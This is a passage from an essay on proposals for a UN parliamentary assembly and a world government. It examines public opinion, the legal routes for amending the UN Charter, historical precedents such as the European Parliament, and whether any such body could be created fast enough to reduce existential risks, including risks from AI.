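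Ghassim thinks this contentment helps explain why global democracy has never attracted as much mass support as some other causes. People who like the idea in a survey may not care enough to protest or change their vote. There is some evidence that a party could still win votes by proposing it. When Fabre and colleagues asked people to choose between invented party programmes, including a global democratic assembly on climate change made a programme 8 to 12 points more likely to win in France, in Germany and among Americans who were not Republicans.

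### Would the public refuse?

Surveys show that the public might accept a world parliament or world government. Opponents were not a majority in any of the 101 countries in Nira Data's survey, where people could easily stay neutral. When people had to choose, most of those outside the United States supported a democratic world government with limited responsibilities.

Ghassim and Pauli overstate public support when they say that reformers have "strong popular mandates". Respondents approved of a short description, but a mandate normally requires people to know roughly what they are agreeing to. Another poll suggests that people may not distinguish much between weak and strong institutions. Global Governance Forum reports that 62 per cent of respondents in 12 countries supported a UN parliamentary network that would only inform parliamentarians and collect their views. That is close to the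 60 per cent who supported a parliament with binding laws in YouGov's poll, although the two polls covered different countries.

Mild approval might be enough for an advisory assembly, which would require little sacrifice from most people and could not overrule their governments. A federal world government would need voters to accept being outvoted on matters they cared about and, under some plans, to give up their national armies. It would also need support in particular countries. Whether or not governments follow public opinion, large majorities in Egypt and Kenya cannot make up for opposition in the United States, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and can veto any change to the UN Charter.

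## Whether either body could be created, and whether one leads to the other

Only governments can vote in the General Assembly, sign treaties or ratify changes to the UN Charter, so public approval alone would not create either institution. About half of the governments could set up an advisory parliamentary assembly, but a federal world government that controlled the most destructive weapons would need the consent of nearly every state that has them. Many advocates therefore want to begin with the assembly and hope it will grow.

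### Four legal routes

| Route | Votes required | Can one permanent member stop it? | What it could create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body under Article 22 | A majority of the General Assembly members voting | No | An advisory assembly |
| Separate treaty | The agreement of the states that join | No, but it can stay out | Any institution, with authority only over its members |
| Amendment under Article 108 | 129 votes in the General Assembly, then 129 ratifications, including the permanent five | Yes, by not ratifying | A world legislature or government |
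| Review conference under Article 109 | 129 votes in the General Assembly and any nine in the Security Council to call it; two-thirds of the conference to propose changes; 129 ratifications, including the permanent five | It cannot stop the conference, but can stop any change to the Charter | A world legislature or government |

The United Nations Charter names six principal organs, and Article 22 lets the General Assembly set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs for its own work. The Security Council has no part in the decision, so nobody can veto it. If all 193 members voted, 97 votes in favour would be enough, and abstentions would lower that number. The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council this way in 2006, by 170 votes to 4, although the United States voted against it.

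A bare majority of the General Assembly could create a parliamentary assembly but might be unable to fund it, because budget questions need two-thirds of the members voting. The General Assembly also has no power to make law for states, so it cannot give that power to a subsidiary body.

A separate treaty would avoid both the veto and the limits on the General Assembly's powers. Perhaps 20 or 30 willing states could found a parliament and let others join later. Strauss and Falk (2024), who have argued for a global parliament since the 1990s, say that such an assembly "would not be constituted by states", unlike the UN. They think it could gradually bring states under a democratic rule of law, though it would have to struggle to keep a reputation for independence.

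The International Criminal Court shows what a treaty can and cannot do without the great powers. Governments adopted its statute in 1998, it began work in 2002, and about 120 countries now belong. It can try individuals, as federalists want a world court to do. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined, and the court has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects. A parliament founded by 20 or 30 states might be a useful pilot, but it could not restrain a nuclear power that stayed out.

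The only routes that could give a UN body authority over everyone are in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, the Charter's amendment rules. Articles 108 and 109 have the same ratification requirement, and each government ratifies under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block a change that every other country had accepted.

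All five permanent members must ratify, which is a severe requirement even if each is fairly willing. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that all five would. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Their decisions would not be independent, however, since one government's ratification might embarrass or reassure the others.

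### The conference that never met

Many of the smaller countries at the 1945 San Francisco conference disliked the veto. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), Justin Haner, a political scientist who supports a review, calls Article 109 part of a "San Francisco promise". Delegates accepted the Charter on the understanding that they could reconsider it within about ten years. Haner quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, who acknowledged that the other countries would not have accepted the Charter without a chance to review it.

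Article 109 of the UN Charter put the question of calling a Charter review conference on the General Assembly's agenda in 1955 if none had met by then. For that year only, the decision required just a simple majority of the General Assembly and the votes of any seven of the Security Council's then eleven members. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* predicted outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but noted reservations among Commonwealth, western European, Scandinavian and "neutralist" governments about deciding at that time.

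On 21 November 1955 the General Assembly decided, by 43 votes to 6 with 9 abstentions, to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", according to a United Nations list of resolutions. The UN then had 60 members, so the 43 votes would also have met the ordinary two-thirds requirement. The Security Council agreed on 16 December. The voting record of *Resolution 110* (1955) shows nine votes in favour, a Soviet vote against and a French abstention. The Soviet vote did not block the decision, because Article 109 requires only a set number of votes at this stage and gives the permanent members no veto.

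The General Assembly then referred the question of a date to a committee of all its members. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959), most speakers thought a review would be useful but that the time was "not propitious". Ghana, Ceylon and the Philippines wanted to fix a date. The Soviet Union, Romania and Poland objected to any conference, saying that the Charter was adequate as it stood. They also said that a review would be inadmissible while the government in Taipei, rather than the one in Beijing, held China's seat. The committee voted 71 to none, with 9 abstentions, to stay in existence and report again.

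The committee was still reporting in 1967, when the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* recommended keeping it in existence without setting a date. Any member could ask the Secretary-General to reconvene it, and the Secretary-General would consult the other members before deciding whether to do so.

The Soviet Union opposed the conference throughout but had no legal power to stop it. The conference never met because most of the countries that liked the idea kept postponing it. Supporters of a new review can proceed despite a permanent member's opposition, but they also need a large majority that wants a conference enough to hold one while the great powers are hostile to each other, since there may never be a time when they are not.

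### How the Security Council grew in 1965

The enlargement of the Security Council is the best precedent for changing the Charter against the initial wishes of great powers. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, but the Security Council still had only six elected seats. On 17 December the General Assembly voted to add four more, by 97 votes to 11 with 4 abstentions, according to the record of its *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963). France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. China, then represented by the Taipei government, was the only permanent member to vote in favour.

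The debate shows how the African and Asian countries prevailed. Bulgaria's delegate said that an amendment could not lawfully take effect because only four of the five permanent members were properly seated. He wanted to redistribute the existing seats and begin talks before any vote. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, wanted to vote immediately and negotiate ratification afterwards. Indonesia's delegate supported that position by quoting Beijing's message that the size of the councils and China's representation were "two matters of an entirely different nature".

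All five permanent members had ratified the amendment by 31 August 1965, when it came into force. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, suggests that the influence of so many new members changed their calculation. This is plausible because the United States and the Soviet Union were then competing for support in Africa and Asia, and neither would have wanted to be the country that kept African and Asian states off the Council.

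The enlargement also took little from the permanent members. They had needed two other votes to pass a resolution that all five supported, and now they needed four, but each kept its veto. Ryan accepts that it is harder to get powerful states to give up a privilege than to accept additional members. Later amendments were similarly modest, and no amendment has removed a power from a permanent member. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the later ones doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members in 1973 and raised the number of Security Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine, in line with the Council's new size.

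So the precedent is encouraging for a parliamentary assembly created as a new advisory organ, which would not remove any country's veto, but much less so for a world legislature whose laws would bind the United States and China.

### The campaign for a review

Support for a review conference has grown since 2024. In November of that year the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for one under Article 109. In September 2025 a network of campaigners, diplomats and scholars launched a coalition named after the article. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) says the foundation supports the coalition. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, gave a US$1 million grant for the coalition's secretariat and its work with diplomats, according to Democracy Without Borders.

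Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the campaign the same month, according to Haner. In mid-2026 Romania called for a conference, while a German representative described the initiative only as "interesting". Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start considering amendments. In September the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed, but Ryan does not quote her asking for a conference.

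The Club de Madrid, a forum of former leaders, also backs the campaign. In a policy brief from the summer of 2026, quoted in Article 109 (2026), the club calls for a conference to rebalance power between rich countries and the global South. It also calls for global and regional institutions to have more power to regulate and raise money. A world body with those powers would be a step towards what federalists propose. But the club's members no longer govern, and the club itself belongs to the coalition.

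Six governments have clearly asked for a conference or endorsed the campaign: Brazil, India, South Africa, Kazakhstan, The Gambia and Romania. Others may have done so more quietly, but 129 are required, and none of the six is a permanent member of the Security Council. Haner also mentions that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025. That is weak evidence of support for a conference, because nearly every government wants some reform of the UN, including governments that want it smaller.

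The campaign needs nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council. If all five permanent members refused, it would need nine of the ten elected members, so two reluctant elected members could stop it. If one permanent member agreed, it would need only eight elected members.

Under the campaign's ambitious timetable, the General Assembly would approve a resolution in 2027, preparations would follow, and the conference would begin in 2030 (Global Governance Forum, *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*).

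Some governments fear that a conference would make the Charter worse, for instance by weakening its human rights commitments. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, replies in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that attempts in the General Assembly to weaken norms on climate, gender and human rights have failed to win two-thirds of the votes. That is good evidence that a regressive amendment would fail, and it would also need the consent of all five permanent members. The voting record is less reassuring about declarations, which, as Ryan points out, a conference could adopt without ratification.

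States may find it harder to agree on changes to the UN Charter than to agree to hold a conference. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan (the G4) want permanent seats on the Security Council for themselves and others. In the 2026 reform talks, they said that more than 110 members had explicitly supported expanding both the permanent and the elected seats, according to a United Nations transcript. They described this as well above a majority, but it is short of the two-thirds majority of 129. Those negotiations have continued since 2009 without agreement on a package. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed negotiations could make a review feasible despite such failures. Better design might help states compromise, but it would not give a government that benefits from the veto a reason to give it up.

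Ryan's more modest argument for the conference is that, even if no amendment ever took effect, members could agree on how to interpret the existing Charter. For example, they could insist on the neglected rule that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. They could also build on the General Assembly's 2022 decision to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. Interpretation has changed how the Charter works before, without any amendment to the text. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long accepted that an abstention does not block a decision.

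The conference could also recommend that the General Assembly create a parliamentary assembly under Article 22. This may be the most realistic connection between the two campaigns, because no permanent member could block the assembly's creation. However, the General Assembly doesn't need a conference to do this, and no government has yet persuaded it to vote on the idea.

### Whether an assembly grows into a legislature

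Brauer and Bummel, like other advocates, expect the parliamentary assembly to grow in stages into an elected world parliament. In a 2013 statement published by the UNPA Campaign, Alfred de Zayas, then a UN independent expert, used the European Parliament as the model for turning a consultative body into a legislature.

The European Parliament began with very little power. Its forerunner, the Common Assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community, first met in September 1952 with 78 members sent by the parliaments of six countries. It could not pass or amend laws, but from the start it had the important power to dismiss the High Authority, the Community's executive, by a two-thirds vote.

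Its later growth took more than half a century:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1958 | The assembly began to serve the new European Economic Community as well, with a right to be consulted on many laws |
| 1970 and 1975 | Governments signed treaties giving it powers over the budget, including the power to reject it |
| 1979 | Voters elected its members directly for the first time |
| 1987 | The Single European Act gave it more influence over laws on the common market |
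| 1993 | The Maastricht Treaty let it share lawmaking with governments in some areas |
| 2009 | The Treaty of Lisbon made shared lawmaking the normal procedure |

Members of the European Parliament skilfully used small powers to get bigger ones. In December 1979, a few months after the first direct election, they rejected the whole budget. In 1980 the European Court of Justice struck down a law on isoglucose, a sweetener, because governments had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. Members could then delay a law by withholding their opinion, so governments had a reason to bargain with them.

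This advisory assembly became a legislature, and each large step required every member government to agree. The governments repeatedly chose to strengthen a parliament that could then outvote them, which is evidence against the view that states never give up such powers.

But the comparison with the UN is weak in an important respect. The European Communities could make binding law before the Parliament had any real say in making it. Members therefore campaigned for a role in decisions that governments were already making together, and they could argue that voters had lost control of those decisions. The General Assembly makes almost no binding law, so a UN parliamentary assembly would have very little lawmaking to share in. Governments would first have to give the UN the power to legislate, which is a much larger step than letting elected members share a power that already exists.

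The European assembly also had a court to enforce its rights. The International Court of Justice could not annul a General Assembly resolution on the ground that diplomats had ignored a UN parliamentary assembly. The European governments were few, democratic and allied, and could expect large gains from a common market.

Most international assemblies have remained advisory:

| Assembly | First met | Who chooses the members | Power to make law |
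|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly | 1949 | National parliaments | None, though it elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights |
| European Parliament | 1952 | Voters, since 1979 | Shared with governments |
| NATO Parliamentary Assembly | 1955 | National parliaments | None |
| Central American Parliament | 1991 | Mainly voters | None |
| East African Legislative Assembly | 2001 | National parliaments | Passes laws, if every head of state assents |
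| Pan-African Parliament | 2004 | National parliaments | None |

The Council of Europe's assembly is older than the European Parliament and had many of the same countries and politicians, but it never became a legislature, so time and ambition are not enough to turn an assembly into one. Direct election is not enough either, since the Central American Parliament is directly elected but cannot make binding law. The East African Legislative Assembly does make law, but its founding treaty gave it that role from the start.

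The Pan-African Parliament most resembles the proposed UN assembly in its diversity and lack of power. In 2014, African leaders adopted a protocol that would let it propose model laws and make binding ones in areas the leaders chose. Ten years later, only about half of the 28 countries needed had ratified it, even though the parliament's members had lobbied hard, as advocates expect members of a UN assembly to do.

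Only one of the roughly forty international parliamentary assemblies, the European Parliament, seems to have grown from an advisory body into a full partner in lawmaking. That ratio is at best a rough guide, since some assemblies are young and others never sought such a role. Still, such growth looks rare, and a UN assembly would start without the advantages the European Parliament had.

Advocates also face a dilemma in presenting the plan. The more convincingly they argue that the assembly will one day make law, the more reason governments protective of their sovereignty have to vote against creating it. If advocates promise that it will remain advisory, they lose much of their argument that it leads to a body capable of restraining great powers. European leaders faced this problem in 1957 and openly wrote the goal of direct elections into the treaty, but took more than twenty years to hold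 the first.

### Deplano's objection

The legal scholar Deplano (2020), in *The parliament of the world?*, argues that the assembly's stated aims are incompatible with the UN as it exists. She examines the version that the European Parliament endorsed in 2018, a new primary organ that would represent people directly and pass binding legislation. She concludes that changes this radical would amount to abandoning the UN for a new system of international cooperation.

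Her conclusion is persuasive for a world parliament with binding powers. The Charter is based on the equality of states, does not require members to be democracies, and reserves most binding decisions on peace and security for the Security Council. An elected chamber with lawmaking powers would change all three. In 1945 the founders rejected a smaller change, a proposal by the Philippines to give the General Assembly itself legislative powers.

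The objection hardly affects the first stage, because an assembly that only advised the General Assembly would fit easily under Article 22. Campaigners could accept that the final stage would amount to founding a new organisation, since governments got from the Coal and Steel Community to a very different EU through a series of treaties. Whether the permanent five would ratify the result matters more than whether it is called a reformed UN or a replacement.

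A UN parliamentary assembly that developed as the European Parliament did would still fall well short of a federal world government. The European Parliament gained powers over markets, farming and the environment, but each EU government can still block most decisions on defence, more than seventy years after the Common Assembly first met. Such an assembly might eventually help to write rules for laboratories or AI companies, but nothing in the European record suggests that it would gain control of nuclear weapons.

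### Is a world state inevitable or impossible?

Alexander Wendt thinks that the long-run outcome does not depend on any particular plan. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues roughly as follows:

1. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and they will fight for that recognition when others deny it.
2. Under anarchy, military technology tends to become more destructive, so these struggles become more costly.
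3. States respond by accepting more restraint, first by recognising one another's sovereignty, then by settling disputes peacefully, and later by defending one another against any aggressor.
4. Each of these arrangements remains unstable while some people or states can still be denied recognition by force.
5. Only a world state, with a monopoly of legitimate force, can guarantee recognition for everyone, so the process will continue until there is one.

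Wendt's world state could be quite decentralised. It would not need a single army as long as it could command a common response to threats. He guesses that it will take up to 200 years to form.

Long-run history partly supports him. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had hundreds of thousands of independent political communities three thousand years ago, and it now has about 200 states. But most of the mergers happened through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous. The number of states has also risen sharply since 1945, and many peoples have sought recognition by leaving a larger state rather than joining one.

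In Wendt's theory, states are supposed to learn from increasingly destructive wars that anarchy does not protect them. This happened to some extent after 1918 and 1945, because there were survivors who could learn from those wars. If the next such war caused human extinction, the process would end without a world state. Wendt's argument therefore shows at most that a world state is likely if humanity survives long enough.

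John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that great powers will never submit to a world state. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from the same anarchy but reaches the opposite conclusion. Great powers can always hurt each other, and none can be certain what another intends, now or later. A state under attack can't rely on anyone to rescue it, so its safest course is to be as powerful as possible. A state that handed its weapons to a world government would be trusting its survival to whoever controlled that government.

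Mearsheimer's theory explains much of the record on arms control, including the failure of the Baruch Plan. It explains the European Union less well, since France and Germany tied their economies together after three wars in seventy years. Mearsheimer can reply that American troops protected both countries, so neither had to fear the other. On that reading, European unity depended on a stronger outside power, and the world as a whole has none.

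"Never" is still too strong, because the theory assumes that having its own weapons makes a state safer. If a technology endangered its owner as much as its rivals, a government that cared only about survival might prefer common control, as it would in the version of the two-state race where nobody gains by racing alone. Mearsheimer's argument is convincing for weapons that give an advantage, which are the ones federalists most want to control.

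Wendt expects a world state in a century or two, and Mearsheimer expects none. Their disagreement matters less for existential risk than it seems to, because neither gives any reason to expect a world state in the next few decades.

### Is any route fast enough?

Governments have sometimes changed international institutions quickly, so the legal steps themselves need not take long.

| Change | Closest precedent | How long it took |
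|---|---|---|
| An advisory body under Article 22 | The Human Rights Council, from agreement in principle to first meeting (2005–06) | 9 months |
| A new treaty organisation | The International Criminal Court, from adoption of its statute to starting work (1998–2002) | 4 years |
| A Charter amendment | The larger Security Council, from vote to entry into force (1963–65) | 20 months |
| An advisory assembly that comes to share lawmaking | The European Parliament (1952–93) | 41 years |

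These figures leave out the campaigning beforehand, which usually takes longer. The campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly, for example, has lasted nearly twenty years. A new Charter would take effect in about 2033 under three optimistic assumptions: that the review conference begins in 2030, as its supporters hope, that it agrees on the Charter within a year, and that states ratify it as quickly as they ratified the 1963 amendment.

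If the General Assembly created the parliamentary assembly in 2028 and it developed at the European Parliament's pace, it would begin to share lawmaking in 2069. If Ord's estimate of one in six for the century were spread evenly over time, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 7 per cent during those 41 years and about 31 per cent over Wendt's 200 years. An even spread probably understates the risk in the early decades, because much of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and some researchers expect the most dangerous AI systems within years. If they are right, most of the risk would come before a world legislature could reduce it.

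An advisory assembly is the only proposed body that could plausibly be operating within a few years. It could only hold hearings and make recommendations, while governments might have to make binding decisions within months. Negotiations among the few countries that have the technology, such as the talks on AI between the United States and China, can move faster because fewer governments have to consent.

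The Security Council is already the quickest way to make law that binds the whole world. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. It could order every state to license dangerous AI systems or pathogen research just as quickly, if it had the votes and no permanent member objected. A Charter amendment also needs the consent of all five permanent members, so it would fail if they disagreed about whether a danger was urgent. If they agreed, they could act through the Council at once. A world government would still have an advantage in the long run, because no single government could later block enforcement.

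Crises can also make governments accept proposals they had refused. The UN was created in about fourteen months, around the end of the Second World War. The great powers drafted its outline in the late summer of 1944, fifty countries completed the Charter the following June, and it came into force in October 1945. A limited nuclear war or a serious AI accident might create a similar opportunity.

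Nobody should rely on a disaster to bring about either body, because the first disaster might leave no survivors, and frightened governments might choose a surveillance state over a federation with careful limits. But leaders would probably adopt whichever plan was ready after a sudden catastrophe, which is a good reason to work out seat formulas, inspection powers and safeguards in advance. When governments founded the UN in 1945, they could draw on the experience of the League of Nations and months of preparatory drafting.
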